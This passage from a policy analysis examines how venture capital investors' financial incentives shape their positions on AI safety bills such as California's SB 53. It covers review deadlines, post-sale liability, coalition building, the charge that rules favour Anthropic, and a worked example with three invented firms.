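SB 53 also requires a developer to count its affiliates' revenue, potentially including that of major investors, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A startup with a very large shareholder might therefore lose its exemption. Supporters could remove that worry with a small change, by counting only the revenue of companies that control the developer.

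### Setting a deadline for reviews

If investors with limited time fear delay most, a bill that requires approval before release should meet less resistance when the regulator must decide by a fixed date. Suppose reviews usually take three months, but one in ten takes two years. For an investor who requires 25% a year and expects $1 billion when the review ends, the average cost of waiting is about $85 million. A firm three-month limit would reduce it to $54 million.

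The New York investors' complaint about auditors supports this idea, because they objected to the wait as well as the expense. But they didn't mention fund life in their letter, and anyone who wants a company to grow quickly could make the same complaint. Also, no investor is known to have dropped its opposition in return for a deadline.

A review deadline may fail because the regulator has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for review before release is effective only to the extent that the government's AI testing centre has the staff and tools to keep up. If five developers each released four major models a year and every review took three months, the centre would need to run an average of five reviews at once. With staff for only two, it would miss most of its deadlines. The bill would then have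 to specify whether a late decision counts as approval, which would let untested models through, or as refusal, which would give investors no protection from delay.

### Making investors liable after they sell

Character.AI's venture investors had sold their shares before the lead lawsuit over harm to its users, and Kentucky's lawsuit named none of them. A law that let victims recover money from former shareholders would give a fund's general partner a reason to care about harm that occurs after the fund sells its shares. The case for such a law relies on the prediction that funds neglect this harm because they expect to have sold by then.

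A milder version would hold back part of the sale price. If a fund had to leave 10% of a $1 billion payout in reserve for three years without earning a return, the delay would cost the fund about $49 million in present value at a 25% required return, even if nobody made a claim. If the company caused serious harm, the fund would lose up to the full $100 million reserve.

Either version would probably unite venture firms that otherwise disagree, because even a biotech investor with no interest in an AI testing rule would fear a precedent that weakened limited liability. Funds also pay out their proceeds and close, so victims might have to pursue hundreds of limited partners, including pension funds. Supporters would probably get more from requiring the developer to carry insurance, because the coverage could continue after the developer's shareholders change.

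### Finding allies with different interests

If GPs listen to the founders they want to fund, founders are the most promising allies. Steve Newman, who co-founded eight technology startups, publicly backed SB 53, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. The bill's registered supporters also included the AI startup Elicit and an investment fund, Trevi Digital Assets. But these are only a few supporters, and the 2017 survey of technology founders found widespread distrust of regulation. A coalition that claimed to speak for founders could easily find that most of them disagreed.

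Insurers are natural allies too, because they lose money on disasters, but no registered supporter of SB 53 is recognisably an insurer. They might also ask for a cap on damages, which would make their losses more predictable but leave victims with less compensation.

Organisations that promote independent testing have been more active. Fathom, which wants a competitive market of outside verifiers, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute both praised the first FRONTIER Act. A company that sells such tests would gain customers from the bill. It is therefore a reliable ally on audits, but not necessarily on the strictest bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would have the government do the testing. Auditors may also compete by being lenient. Bullock raised this objection to a draft bill from Anthropic that would have let evaluators certify themselves.

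The limited partners who invest in venture funds have the strongest theoretical reason to disagree with the general partners who run them. Suppose a pension fund has $100 billion, including $200 million in a venture fund that invests in AI companies. A safety rule that lowers the venture fund's value by 5% costs the pension fund $10 million. An AI accident that lowers the value of everything else it owns by 0.1% costs it about $100 million. The rule is worth having for the pension fund if it reduces the probability of such an accident by more than about 10 percentage points.

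There seems to be no well-documented case of a limited partner (LP) making a venture firm change its position on AI rules or its political spending. An LP that complains may lose its place in a successful firm's next fund, and it can't easily object to donations that the firm's partners make with their own money. Any pressure may happen in private, where outsiders wouldn't see it.

The University of California, whose pension and endowment money is partly in venture funds, registered its support for SB 53. But the university had a separate reason to support the bill, which also planned a public computing cluster to be housed there if possible. Supporters who want LPs' help could start with a smaller request, such as that LPs ask GPs to disclose their lobbying positions each year.

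### What opponents can offer

A broad startup coalition helps opponents of AI safety rules because lawmakers are more likely to sympathise with small companies than with the owners of OpenAI. It also fits the free-rider prediction, since one large firm can pay for a campaign that hundreds of small ones support. The American Innovators Network calls its members "Little Tech". In a memo on New York's bills, it said it supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications", according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025).

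This coalition is weakest when a bill exempts its members. After Newsom signed SB 53, the network said it shared the law's aim of transparency but feared fifty different sets of state rules (American Innovators Network's *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025)). That concern is reasonable for a startup that expects to grow, but not urgent for a company with six employees. Startups may also want rules that hurt the coalition's main backer, as the open banking dispute suggests.

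A single federal standard appeals to almost every company that sells across state lines. It should especially attract investors who plan to sell their stakes soon, because even a three-year suspension of state laws might last until they do. The risk is that Congress passes a strict standard. An investor who has spent years asking for national rules will find it awkward to oppose the MONITOR Act by arguing that Congress should stay out of AI.

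Opponents of strict rules have done best so far by supporting narrower ones. Tech:NYC used California's law as an alternative to the original RAISE Act, and Hochul adopted most of it. If investors mainly fear rules that could keep an outlier off the market, they give up little by accepting disclosure requirements when lawmakers drop a release ban in return. But a narrow law can lead to broader regulation. New York's new office may write further rules, and Bores called SB 53 "merely a first step". A GP who expects this has reason to fight even a mild bill, which may help explain why Andreessen Horowitz still objected to SB 53.

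### The charge of helping Anthropic

Critics of safety rules, including Marc Andreessen, argue that leading developers want regulation because it keeps rivals out. They usually target Anthropic because it funds Public First Action and backed SB 53 alongside many safety groups. In its letter to California lawmakers, Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A company that already does what a rule requires has to change little, while a competitor may have to hire staff and slow down.

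Fixed costs make the charge more plausible. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% for one with $100 million. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the same cost would be at most 2%. The threshold therefore protects small challengers from most of the burden, though a company that has just crossed it still pays proportionately more than Anthropic.

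The safety groups have also opposed Anthropic when its interests differed from theirs. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and required the government to go to court to block a dangerous model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Anthropic's head of federal affairs then said the preemption language would change. A month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups had asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies".

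These disputes are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't control the safety coalition, but the coalition's bills could still help Anthropic. The better test is whether each bill requires practices that only one developer already has, and how much compliance would cost a smaller rival. Supporters could most convincingly answer the charge that their bills favor Anthropic by backing a provision it dislikes, as many of them did when they rejected preemption.

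### Three invented firms and one bill

Suppose Congress considers a bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to get federal approval before each major release, with no deadline for the decision, and would make them liable for severe harm. A $3 million campaign for or against the bill would change its chance of passing by five percentage points. Each venture capital firm's partners receive 20% of any gain to their funds and pay for campaigns themselves.

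Alder, a large firm, has $6 billion in a private frontier developer and $4 billion in AI startups. Its partners expect the bill to lower the developer's value by 8% and raise the startups' value by 1%, because customers will trust the underlying models more. Alder would lose $440 million overall. A campaign against the bill would be worth $22 million to its funds on average and $4.4 million to its partners, so the partners have a financial reason to pay for it alone.

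Birch is a small firm with $240 million in sixty startups that build medical and legal tools on other companies' models. If those investments also gained 1%, Birch would make $2.4 million. The campaign's effect on the bill would be worth only $24,000 to Birch's partners.

Cedar owns $3 billion of shares in a listed developer that already tests its models thoroughly and has endorsed the bill. Cedar expects the bill to slow careless rivals and raise the value of its stake by 3%, or $90 million. A campaign in favour would be worth $900,000 to Cedar's partners, less than it would cost, so they should leave the campaigning to the developer.

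| Firm | Predicted position | Predicted spending | Amendment that would change the prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Opposition | About $3 million | A firm 60-day limit on reviews | High on position, low on spending |
| Birch | Mild support, probably unspoken | None | Liability for companies that build on others' models | Low on position, high on spending |
| Cedar | Quiet support | None, or a small contribution | Letting developers approve their own test results | Moderate on both |

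If the review deadline reduced the developer's expected loss from 8% to 3%, Alder would still lose $140 million and oppose the bill. But the campaign would be worth only $1.4 million to Alder's partners, so they should stop paying for it alone. That could be a success for the bill's supporters. If the amendment to extend liability lowered the value of Birch's startups by 5%, Birch would become an opponent, but it still couldn't justify a $3 million campaign. The change that affects Cedar would let careless rivals avoid the cost of proper testing, which would remove Cedar's reason to support the bill.

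Alder is perhaps 80% likely to oppose the rules, because it has a financial interest in doing so and technology investors generally distrust regulation. It is at most 50% likely to pay for its own campaign. Sequoia and Khosla Ventures own shares in OpenAI, but neither is known to have funded Leading the Future.

Birch will almost certainly spend none of its own money, and it probably won't offer even mild support. The New York letter shows that investors with no obvious stake in a frontier developer may still object, and a gain of $2.4 million is too small to outweigh the beliefs of Birch's partners. Cedar's support is perhaps 60% likely in private but only 20% likely in public, because no venture firm known to own part of Anthropic joined the company on SB 53's list of supporters. These percentages are judgements, not estimates from a dataset. If a partner at any of the three firms had already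 given a speech about AI regulation, it would probably be a better guide to that firm's position than these calculations.
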